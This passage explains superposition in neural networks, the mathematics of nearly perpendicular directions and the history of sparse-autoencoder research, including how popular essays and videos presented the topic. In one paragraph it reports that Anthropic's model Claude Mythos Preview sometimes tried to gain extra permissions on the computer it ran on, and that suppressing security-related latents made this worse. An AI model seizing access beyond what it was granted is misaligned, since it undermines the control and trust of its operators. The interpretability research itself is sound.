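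In 2022, only the step from sparse, numerous features to superposition had direct experimental support, and only in toy models. The safety premise is much more demanding than the rest. A dictionary with 99 per cent of a model's features would greatly help a researcher understand what the model is doing on a particular input, but it would not rule out a given behaviour, because the missing 1 per cent might cause it.

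### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues used the phrase "solution to superposition" for any method that makes it possible to list all the features. They saw three approaches and thought all three were feasible in toy models but very difficult in large language models.

One way to deal with superposition is to train models without it. This is easy in the toy models. A penalty on the total size of the middle layer's activations, λ‖h‖_1, removes superposition by eliminating the less important features, but it raises the loss. In a language model the loss could rise a lot, because superposition may let a model with n neurons perform like a much larger one without it. But the main constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation because it divides them into blocks and runs only a few blocks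 on each input. The Anthropic team therefore thought that competitive models without superposition might still be possible. Anthropic later gave up this approach, partly because training can favour polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

Another is to train an ordinary model and then use dictionary learning to find an overcomplete basis, the full set of directions in which the model stores its features. This leaves the model's performance untouched. But the team saw four difficulties:

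- Nobody knows how many features to look for.
- The features are "virtual neurons", at one remove from the parts the model actually consists of.
- The scale is enormous. For a large model, the data would be a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many directions as the layer has neurons.
- Interference no longer helps. During training it pushes a model towards less superposition, but a finished model has whatever amount it has.

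The third approach is a hybrid: train a model with less superposition, then apply dictionary learning to the superposition that remains. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if training has settled on the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, reducing that amount slightly should barely affect the loss. Larger reductions would hurt performance, and the hybrid still needs a dictionary.

The phase changes gave the team some hope of eliminating superposition, since they imply that it disappears completely under some conditions. Even a poorly performing model without superposition would be useful for research, because its neurons would give researchers a list of the true features, which they lack for real models.

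### How much a layer can compute

Theorists have since made the hypothesis's claim about computation more precise, mostly using features that are either on or off. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task that does combine features. Given m features, the network must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise.

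The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of features is to use one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) is the AND of x_1 and x_2. With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To find the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features. If both features are on, all these neurons fire. If only one is on, a neuron fires only if its subset also contains another active feature. When features are sparse, few neurons meet this condition, so the average stays close to zero.

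For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error ε, the number of neurons grows only like log⁸m/ε², where m is the total number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly like √m. These growth rates apply to very large m, and there may be no saving in practice. Shi and colleagues note that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons before any constant factor, which is five times the number of pairs of features.

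Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide network with random weights already represents all the pairwise ANDs, in the sense that a suitable weighted sum of its neurons approximates each one. They take this as a sign that real networks may well use similar constructions. But Shi and colleagues observe that if a researcher can read an AND from random activations, finding one in a trained model doesn't show that the model uses it.

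Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute m′ ANDs. Suppose that one network design can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, depending on how we set its weights. There are at least m′! possible lists, so the weights must hold at least log(m′!) bits, or about m′ log m′. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. It makes no errors, so any number of copies can be chained in sequence.

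A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind, though it can store exponentially many if only a few are active at a time. For 1,000 neurons, the limit on computation is on the order of 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors. This roughly limits the size of the larger network that a real one could simulate. The limit applies to designs that must handle any task in the family, and a particular function may need far fewer neurons. The network that Hänni and colleagues constructed exceeds the limit because it always computes the same set of ANDs.

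### Whether training finds such solutions

These constructions don't guarantee that training would produce anything similar. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute that shows how hard it is to check whether training does so, even in a toy model. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

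Bhagat and colleagues instead traced the advantage to the network's fixed random embedding and its residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Together these made the task equivalent to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the features slightly. The network could lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mx, without computing any additional ReLUs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they started from a network trained with the mixing and trained it further. Their curves come from single runs and they haven't fully explained the mechanism, but this control makes the original interpretation hard to maintain.

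Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and varied the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, it spread the errors over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, although it took an unusual loss here, whereas squared error was enough in the absolute-value experiment. Nobody has a general account of which tasks, architectures and losses lead to computation in superposition.

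### Interference weights

If two layers each store features in superposition, the weights between the layers overlap as well. A researcher who finds all the right features and calculates the connection between each pair will find many connections that are only side effects of this overlap. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights in a July 2025 note, which they describe as very preliminary and comparable to a few minutes' talk at a lab meeting.

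They reused the 2022 toy model with 100 features, 20 dimensions and a density of 0.02. The model's task is to connect each feature to itself, so the diagonal entries of WᵀW are the real weights and the rest are interference. They also tried a test that would work in other models, setting one weight at a time to zero and measuring how the loss changed. Removing a real weight raises the loss, while removing an interference weight leaves it unchanged or lowers it. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. Anthropic had seen similar patterns in a small language model in 2023, which suggests that interference weights exist there too.

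In this model, the real weights are so much larger than the interference weights that a researcher could ignore the small ones. In the language model, the two kinds were similar in size, which made them harder to separate. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained models to approximate a random sparse circuit, ReLU(Ax + v), with 128 features in 16 dimensions. The sizes of the real and interference weights then overlapped, but the team couldn't find a setting in which all the patterns they wanted to reproduce lasted until training fully converged.

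Testing every weight is impractical in a large model because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. The team tried signs of a real weight that take less computation to check, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These looked promising for identifying the weights that matter most to the loss, at least in the toy models.

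The problem directly affects the safety premise, because a claim that deception features play no part in a certain circuit is a claim about weights, and interference gives almost every feature a weak connection to almost every other. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than real ones, but they aren't fully convinced. An attacker may be able to exploit interference weights, since they may be one cause of adversarial examples.

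### Working on the weights instead

Parameter decomposition is one of two newer approaches that start from the weights. It splits a trained model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, aiming for only a few components to matter on any given input. It keeps the idea that a network packs many sparsely used mechanisms into a small space, but it doesn't assume that directions in the activations are the basic units. Braun and colleagues proposed a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025 and tested it on the disputed 50-neuron network, among other cases.

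Olah and colleagues question whether the mechanisms of a larger network would add up this way. Suppose the larger network doubles each of two features, and the smaller one stores both in a single dimension, in opposite directions. One weight of 2 then doubles both features. Adding the two mechanisms would give a weight of 4, so the shared weight looks more like their maximum than their sum. The shared weight could be treated as a single component, but this is less natural in other arrangements, where the features only partly share their weights.

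The other approach returns to the idea of training a more interpretable model from the start, but restricts the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron is linked to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many neurons. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code, the team could strip a model down to a small circuit and explain its parts. Sparse models need far more computation to match the performance of ordinary ones, a drawback much like the one Elhage and colleagues expected from removing superposition. Explaining a specially trained small model also doesn't by itself explain the large ones already in use.

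## What essays and videos told a wider audience

The toy-models paper is long and technical, and writers and video makers soon produced shorter accounts for people who would never read it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, recorded a walkthrough of the paper itself, while others replaced its experiments with a single picture. These essays and videos show what their audience could have learned about superposition, but not how anyone used that knowledge, for example in choosing a research topic.

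In the toy models, superposition works when features are seldom active together and a ReLU removes much of the remaining interference. Most popular accounts conveyed that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, but they differ in whether they included these conditions.

### A bigger AI inside the AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs for a general readership, published *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* on Astral Codex Ten in November 2023, a month after the paper by Bricken and colleagues. SSC Podcast (2023) released an audio version on 1 December. The essay's central image is in its subtitle, "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to get out".

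Alexander starts with a network of 1,000 neurons. If each neuron stood for one concept, the network could know at most 1,000 concepts, and fewer in practice, because recognising dogs also takes subconcepts such as a dog's face. He then draws a pentagon on a graph with one neuron on each axis and puts a concept at each corner. "Dog", for example, is 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second. He explains interference accurately and without formulas, by showing that more corners allow more concepts but also more confusion, since "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

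He keeps several of the original caveats. He uses the plot of the model with 400 features and 30 dimensions to explain that the model represents more concepts when only a few are active at a time. He passes on a friend's warning not to expect pentagons in GPT-4. He also quotes Bricken and colleagues' estimate that an autoencoder for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters.

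Alexander went beyond the evidence in his account of the "bigger AI". Elhage and colleagues offered the larger network as a hypothesis and demonstrated computation in superposition on one task, computing absolute values. Alexander wrote that they prove the real AI can run computations in the simulated one. He also wrote that in the pentagon example an abstract five-neuron AI is in some sense doing all the cognition, but the model behind that example only stores five numbers and reproduces them.

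Alexander also confused the size of the dictionary with the size of the model. Bricken and colleagues studied the same 512-neuron layer each time and enlarged only the dictionary. One of Alexander's examples is a latent for "God", which raises the probability that the next token is "bless", "forbid" or "-zilla". He predicts that an AI with more simulated neurons would separate God from Godzilla. Another example is the word "the" in mathematical text, which has one latent in a dictionary of 512 and three in a dictionary of 16,384: one for machine learning, one for complex analysis, and one for topology and abstract algebra. He calls these dictionaries the smallest and largest AI. The number of concepts in the "bigger AI" therefore depends partly on a setting that the researcher chooses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model contains a definite hidden network.

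Some commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected straight away to the image of a simulated bigger brain. One said the phrase "a bigger brain" led lay readers to think of things like writing notes to extend one's memory. Another argued that nearly all neurons are polysemantic, so calling this simulation is like calling a lever a simulation of a larger lever. In *Open Thread 305*, Alexander listed a comment about simulation among the good ones. He also wondered whether the step from polysemantic to monosemantic units might help scientists understand genomes and cell signalling.

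A third commenter compared features to the sounds of English. Linguists can tell 38 to 49 sounds apart using 14 yes-or-no properties, because each sound has its own combination. The comparison is limited because such a code relies on a speaker making one sound at a time. In discussing neuroscience, Elhage and colleagues similarly note that four on-off neurons can label 16 items, but that a code that dense makes most sense when the items never occur together.

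Alexander used a similar example in a 2026 guide to interpretability methods, Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A cat sitting on a chair would then make all three neurons fire, but so would a cat with some bread. Using three neurons for three concepts also saves no neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, so it could represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but only if few concepts are active at once. The example omits that condition, which the 2023 essay had included.

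The 2023 essay ended by pointing interested readers to alignment jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI and to training programmes such as MATS. It comes closest of these explainers to directly linking an explanation to people's careers.

### How a neuron could know about Michael Jordan

Grant Sanderson explains mathematics to a general audience on his video channel, 3Blue1Brown. Chapter 7 of his deep learning series came out on 31 August 2024, and Justin Sun adapted it as a written lesson. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) shows how a language model could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. It places the fact in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind had reported in December 2023 that facts seem to be stored in MLPs.

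The lesson assumes three nearly perpendicular directions that represent the first name Michael, the last name Jordan, and basketball. One neuron's incoming weights are the sum of the Michael and Jordan directions, so its weighted sum is 2 for the full name and at most 1 for anything else. A bias of −1 and a ReLU turn this into 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan. The neuron's outgoing weights point along the basketball direction, so the block adds "basketball" to the vector only when both names are present.

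Sanderson and Sun explain clearly how a layer reads from some directions and writes to others, and they label their assumptions as assumptions. They also warn that individual neurons very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan, and they offer superposition as a possible reason. GPT-3 has 12,288 dimensions and just under 50,000 neurons in each MLP. They suggest that an MLP might respond to orders of magnitude more features than it has neurons if the model's features use nearly perpendicular directions.

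The essays and videos explain superposition without mentioning that features are rarely active. They treat interference as noise that a model can tolerate, and they discuss how close to perpendicular the directions are, but not how many features are active together. This number matters for the basketball neuron, which has no safety margin because "Michael Phelps" brings it exactly to zero when the directions for the names are perpendicular. If the direction for "Phelps" is instead at 85 degrees to the one for "Jordan", the neuron outputs about 0.09 and adds a little of the basketball direction. Each additional active feature that leans slightly towards "Michael" or "Jordan" increases the output.

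### Ten thousand vectors in 100 dimensions

In the video, Sanderson ran a short program to show how many nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold. It began with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and repeatedly nudged them closer to perpendicular. In the final plot, every angle appeared to lie between 89 and 91 degrees.

The lesson page now says that the code was wrong. Its cost function barely penalised pairs of vectors that pointed in almost the same or opposite directions, and these pairs ended up at the far edges of the plot, where they were easy to miss. Sanderson and Sun now think the result isn't possible with 100,000 vectors. It also isn't possible with the 10,000 that the demonstration used.

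A result called the Welch bound proves this. Take N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, and write v_ia for the entry of vector i along axis a. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If we square the dot products of all pairs, including each vector with itself, and rearrange the sum, we get

Σ_{i,j} (v_i · v_j)² = Σ_{a,b} M_ab², where M_ab = Σ_i v_ia v_ib.

The right-hand side includes the d terms in which a and b are the same axis. The numbers M_aa add up to N, because the squared entries of each vector add up to 1. If d numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/d, with equality when the numbers are all equal. So the whole sum is at least N²/d.

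On the left, N of the terms compare a vector with itself and equal 1. The other N(N − 1) terms must therefore add up to at least N²/d − N, which makes their average at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest term can't be smaller than the average, so some pair of vectors has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((N − d)/(d(N − 1))).

By the Welch bound, any 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions must include a pair whose cosine is at least about 0.0995 in absolute value. That corresponds to an angle of about 84.3 degrees or less, or 95.7 or more if the cosine is negative. Keeping every angle between 89 and 91 degrees requires every cosine to be below about 0.0175 in absolute value, and by the same bound, at most 103 vectors in 100 dimensions can meet that requirement.

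The bound also explains how the plot could look so convincing. Random vectors in 100 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.0100, and no arrangement of 10,000 vectors can bring it below 0.0099. The program could therefore barely reduce the average overlap, and could bring most pairs closer to perpendicular only by concentrating the overlap in a small share of them. In the extreme case, 100 identical vectors would lie along each of 100 perpendicular directions. More than 99 per cent of the pairs would then be exactly perpendicular, and the average would equal the bound. The bound implies that at least 480,000 of the 50 million pairs in Sanderson's plot were more than one degree from perpendicular.

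Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that interference in their linear model depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, whereas compressed sensing often uses coherence, the largest single overlap. The largest overlap can be high even when the average is low.

### What fits in 12,288 dimensions

Sanderson and Sun rightly stand by the broader point that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They derive it from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, we can map any N points into a space with on the order of ln N/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. If the points are the tips of N perpendicular arrows, the mapping almost preserves the arrows' lengths and the distances between their tips, so the angles stay close to 90 degrees. Equivalently, the number of nearly perpendicular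 arrows that fit in d dimensions grows like exp(cε²d), where c is a constant.

For a usable number, we can choose directions at random. The chance that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine larger than c, in either direction, is at most 2exp(−dc²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that are too close is less than N²exp(−dc²/2). This is no more than 1 as long as N is at most

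exp(dc²/4).

The lesson suggests a range of 85 to 95 degrees, so c is cos 85°, or about 0.087. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ directions, more than a million per dimension.

Choosing the directions one at a time yields many more. Each new direction rules out only a fraction 2exp(−dc²/2) of all possible directions, so we can keep adding directions until the excluded regions cover everything. That guarantees about 10²⁰ directions. Nick Yoder, a viewer whose calculations Sanderson and Sun added to the page, put the number at well over 40 billion and probably more than 10¹⁷, which is consistent with that guarantee.

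The random-vector estimate depends heavily on the allowed angle. At 85 degrees, it doubles with every 365 additional dimensions. At 89 degrees, doubling takes about 9,100 additional dimensions, and the formula gives fewer than three vectors for a space the size of GPT-3's. That estimate is useless, since 12,288 perpendicular vectors fit there. Yoder found that a limit of 89 degrees doesn't become interesting until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. The demonstration failed because it combined a strict angle with a small space, but the claim about large language models holds with the looser angle.

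### Directions that fit and features a model can recover

Sanderson and Sun conclude from this that a space with ten times as many dimensions can store far more than ten times as many independent ideas. That is true if storing an idea only means finding a direction for it, but a model also has to read the idea back while others are active.

Suppose six features are active at strength 1, each at 85 degrees to a seventh feature that is absent. The seventh feature's reading is then 6 × 0.087, or 0.52, more than half of what it would be if the feature were fully present. The angle alone therefore keeps this false reading below half only when about five or fewer such features are active.

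Random directions do better than this worst case, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With k active features in 12,288 dimensions, a false reading is typically about √(k/12,288) in size. But if the model has 1.4 × 10¹⁰ features, some false readings will be much larger. Keeping all of them below one half limits k to about 65, so the average feature could be active on only one input in 200 million.

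Elhage and colleagues noticed this problem in 2022. Their compressed-sensing bound allows the total number of features to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions only if the number of *active* features stays fixed. If each feature instead remains active equally often, the total grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

If we ignore the constant, the bound allows 12,288 dimensions to hold about 1.8 million features with a density of 1 in 1,000, or about 890 million with a density of 1 in a million. At either density, ten times as many dimensions can hold only ten times as many features.

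A larger model has to represent rarer features to gain more than that. If the density falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while the number of dimensions rises tenfold, the bound allows about 75 times as many features. Larger models may well learn rarer things, so Sanderson and Sun could still be right that superposition helps explain why performance improves so well with size. That explanation would depend on how rare the additional features are, as well as on geometry.

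Elhage and colleagues derive the bound for a model that recovers every sufficiently sparse input with a small error, and whose weights roughly preserve the lengths of such inputs. A language model might work despite occasional failures, and could then store more than the bound allows. They describe the bound's connection to their toy model as "not entirely straightforward". The lesson needed only one more sentence, saying that the extra room is usable when few of the ideas are active at once.

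### Speaker settings and interference

McCormick's *Reading and Writing with Projections*, a July 2025 tutorial for programmers, shows this condition clearly. McCormick tries to store a stereo's bass, volume and treble settings in two dimensions, using three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. The stored values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 come back as 0.35, −0.1 and −0.25.

All three settings are active, so each reading loses half the sum of the other two. If only the bass were on, a ReLU would restore the original values exactly, but McCormick's decoder doesn't have one. He mentions that activation functions let a model combine features, but doesn't present them as a way to remove interference.

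McCormick turns instead to larger spaces, where his program finds 30 directions in 29 dimensions for the sliders of an equaliser. The largest overlap between any two is 0.0345, which matches the Welch bound of 1/29, so no arrangement could do better. The program also reports the largest overlap alongside the average. Checking the largest overlap would have exposed the mistake in the 3Blue1Brown demonstration.

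The recovered settings are now much closer to the originals, and they improve again with 513 directions in 512 dimensions. McCormick still finds the result surprisingly bad for a single extra feature. He attributes this to storing a value along every direction, whereas a token's vector in a real model probably carries data along only a small subset of them. He calls this sparsity the key to avoiding "catastrophic interference". He also says that models learn groups of well-spaced directions rather than one ideal set. The toy models do something similar, making features that occur together almost perpendicular.

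McCormick's explanation comes at the end, so a reader who stopped at the 4,096-dimensional example might conclude that high dimensions alone solve the problem. But among these central examples, only his failed stereo shows the numbers coming out wrong when several features are active at once.

### Dark matter and "true features"

Other explainers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, the tool meant to undo superposition. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024), a video released on 23 December, takes its title from Chris Olah's analogy between dark matter and the features that a language model contains but researchers have not yet extracted. Published notes on the video list superposition at 6:28 and sparse autoencoders at 6:56, so the video apparently spends about half a minute on superposition before turning to sparse autoencoders. The notes also contrast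 language models with vision models, whose neurons they describe as cleanly detecting faces or cars, although the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats and cars, comes from a vision model.

Unlike the other images, the dark-matter image conveys that even a dictionary with millions of latents is incomplete. But it also relies on the assumption that the missing features exist as separate things that better tools could find. A later video, Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand*, includes a segment on six-dimensional manifolds (curved shapes) that Anthropic found in its model Claude Haiku. These shapes don't fit the simple picture of one direction per concept.

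Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Popular accounts largely dropped this reservation. Alexander's 2023 essay treats latents as the neurons of the hidden AI. Sanderson and Sun recommend "sparse autoencoder" as a search term and describe it as a tool for trying to extract "what the true features are". An interactive explainer from Google PAIR, a research group that works on how people use AI, introduces a map of 16,384 latents with the question of which features the model uses to reason.

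Alexander has since changed his account. In *The Story So Far*, he now states explicitly the assumption that activations really encode concepts. If they do, a sparse autoencoder should find one concept per latent. He calls the method "muddled and subjective", though still good enough for some everyday work, and writes that it generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks such as lie detection.

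He also describes a case in which plausible labels were a poor guide to what latents did. Anthropic was investigating why its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it ran on. When researchers found and suppressed latents related to security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those concepts to recognise actions it should avoid.

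## The record of the move to sparse autoencoders, 2022 to 2024

The popular accounts came too late to have started the turn to sparse autoencoders. When Alexander's essay appeared in November 2023, researchers had been training sparse autoencoders on language models for almost a year. By the time of the 3Blue1Brown lesson, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all built large ones. The essays and videos may have attracted people later, but if an explanation started the turn, it was probably the toy-models paper of September 2022, which specialists read at once.

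### An activation function for readable neurons

Anthropic first tried to get rid of polysemantic neurons by changing how it built models. In June 2022, three months before the toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave the MLP layers of language models a new activation function, meant to push each feature onto a neuron of its own:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its share. If a feature puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on three others, the 4 becomes about 3.8. If a feature puts 1 on each of four neurons, each value drops to 1/4. SoLU therefore weakens a feature much more when it is spread over many neurons than when it is on a single neuron.

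By itself, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The team fixed that by adding an extra layer normalisation, which rescales the whole list of activations to a standard size. The new models then performed as well as ordinary models within 5 per cent of their size. The largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to understand, some of the researchers rated 600 of them, half from ordinary models, without knowing which were which. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the 64-layer model. The team rated 60 neurons from each model, so the smaller rise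 amounts to about five neurons and could easily be chance.

The layer normalisation also caused a problem because it enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can still get through. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition was surviving in the small activations, and that SoLU made some features readable by hiding others more deeply. The raters couldn't have noticed, because they saw only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this way of measuring interpretability.

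### Why Anthropic gave up on special architectures

After the toy models, Anthropic worked on all three approaches to resolving superposition. Bricken and colleagues write that they had expected models without superposition to be possible but to perform much worse. They thought such models would be useful for research even if nobody would want to deploy them. But even their models with only one active neuron at a time had polysemantic neurons. They concluded that this approach could not produce fully monosemantic language models, however much performance they gave up.

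They traced the trouble to cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on. In their example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, cross-entropy is lower when the neuron fires for two features than when it fires for one. With squared error, the two arrangements tie. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present, so the error is 0. When any other feature is present, the model gives each of the three remaining words a probability of 1/3, so the error is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The average over all four features is 1/2. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, so the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2.

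A sparse autoencoder trains on squared error even when the model it is applied to does not. Bricken and colleagues therefore thought that a sparsity penalty could keep superposition out of the autoencoder's dictionary, even though such a penalty had failed to give them monosemantic neurons in the model itself. They had also tried established dictionary-learning methods but found serious problems with overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in a particular sample.

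### Conjecture's interim report

The first of the new SAE studies came from outside Anthropic in December 2022, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published preliminary results in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They started with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They chose 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and generated points by mixing about five of them at a time. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained the autoencoder only on the mixtures. To score it, they took each true direction, found the latent whose direction was closest, and averaged the cosine similarities.

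With a suitable sparsity penalty, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the true directions, even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many latents as features. This surprised the team, who had thought such a simple method might reconstruct the data well but learn the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error did not by itself show that an autoencoder had found the features.

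A real model has no known directions to compare with, so the team looked for indirect signs of success. One was the presence of dead latents, which never activate. In the toy data, these almost never appeared unless the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since dictionaries that have found the true features should contain the same directions.

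The team then trained autoencoders on a language model with 31 million parameters, and the results were poor. The average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. No latents died even in a dictionary of 102,400, which, taken at face value, meant that the layer held more than 100,000 features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge called this very weak evidence, but wrote that if it was right, extracting the features of the largest models might take more resources than training them. They said that building models without superposition, an approach Anthropic later dropped, looked increasingly attractive.

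Sharkey later called these language-model results "underwhelming" and suspected the autoencoders had not trained long enough. He also regretted giving a number, because many people had read too much into it. In April 2023 the team posted a small update on a tiny language model, with only 64 neurons in the layer they studied, and the plots looked much more like those from the toy data. In June and July, other researchers posted replications on toy data and small transformers, and one post tentatively claimed more than 600 monosemantic features in a small language model.

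### Scoring latents with GPT-4

Sharkey also supervised *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The team worked mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

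"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" used a method that OpenAI had published earlier in 2023 to judge thousands of latents without people reading them all. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the third as active on the letter W and words that begin with it, and the fifth as active on legal terms and court cases.

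On average, the latents scored well above the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as independent of each other as possible. But the advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the autoencoder hardly improved on the alternatives in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that the scoring may be unfair there, because late features are often easier to describe by their effect on the next word than by the text that activates them.

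They also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should end with "Bob". They ran the model again with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied the values of selected latents from this run into the original one. This moved the model's prediction towards "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller changes than copying PCA components did. But the sparsest dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, so the edited model never came as close to the target prediction.

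### Four thousand latents from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues followed in October 2023 with a study of an even simpler model, a transformer with a single layer. They chose it partly because a small model probably has fewer features, so a dictionary of manageable size might cover them. It also let them read a latent's effect on the next word almost directly from the weights. They split the layer's 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, then excluded from the analysis 168 that were dead and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

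One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training data, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar, and the one with the closest activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages in which Arabic is only a small part. When the team set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second model from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated with the first's at 0.91.

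The team had picked this latent because it was easy to test. To compare typical latents with typical neurons, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random selection of both without knowing which was which. This time the examples covered the whole range of activation, which corrected the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. The median latent scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

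In an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude used a written description of each latent or neuron to guess which words it made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where chance would give 50. The gap was much narrower than in the human ratings, which came from a single rater who had worked on the project.

Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. The model's loss increased by 21 per cent of the amount it would have if the layer had been removed, so the dictionary kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5 per cent. The researchers warned against reading these figures as the share of the model they understood, because not every latent was interpretable and each further gain would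 probably require more additional latents than the last.

### From one layer to Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

In 2024, the largest companies applied the method to full-sized models. They first had to correct a flaw in the sparsity penalty. Sharkey had pointed out that the penalty would make latents systematically too small, and a reader of Conjecture's report then gave an example. Suppose an autoencoder with one latent has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the latent's value, (2 − x)² + x. The loss is lowest at x = 1.5 rather than 2, because that is where its slope, 2(x − 2) + 1, is zero.

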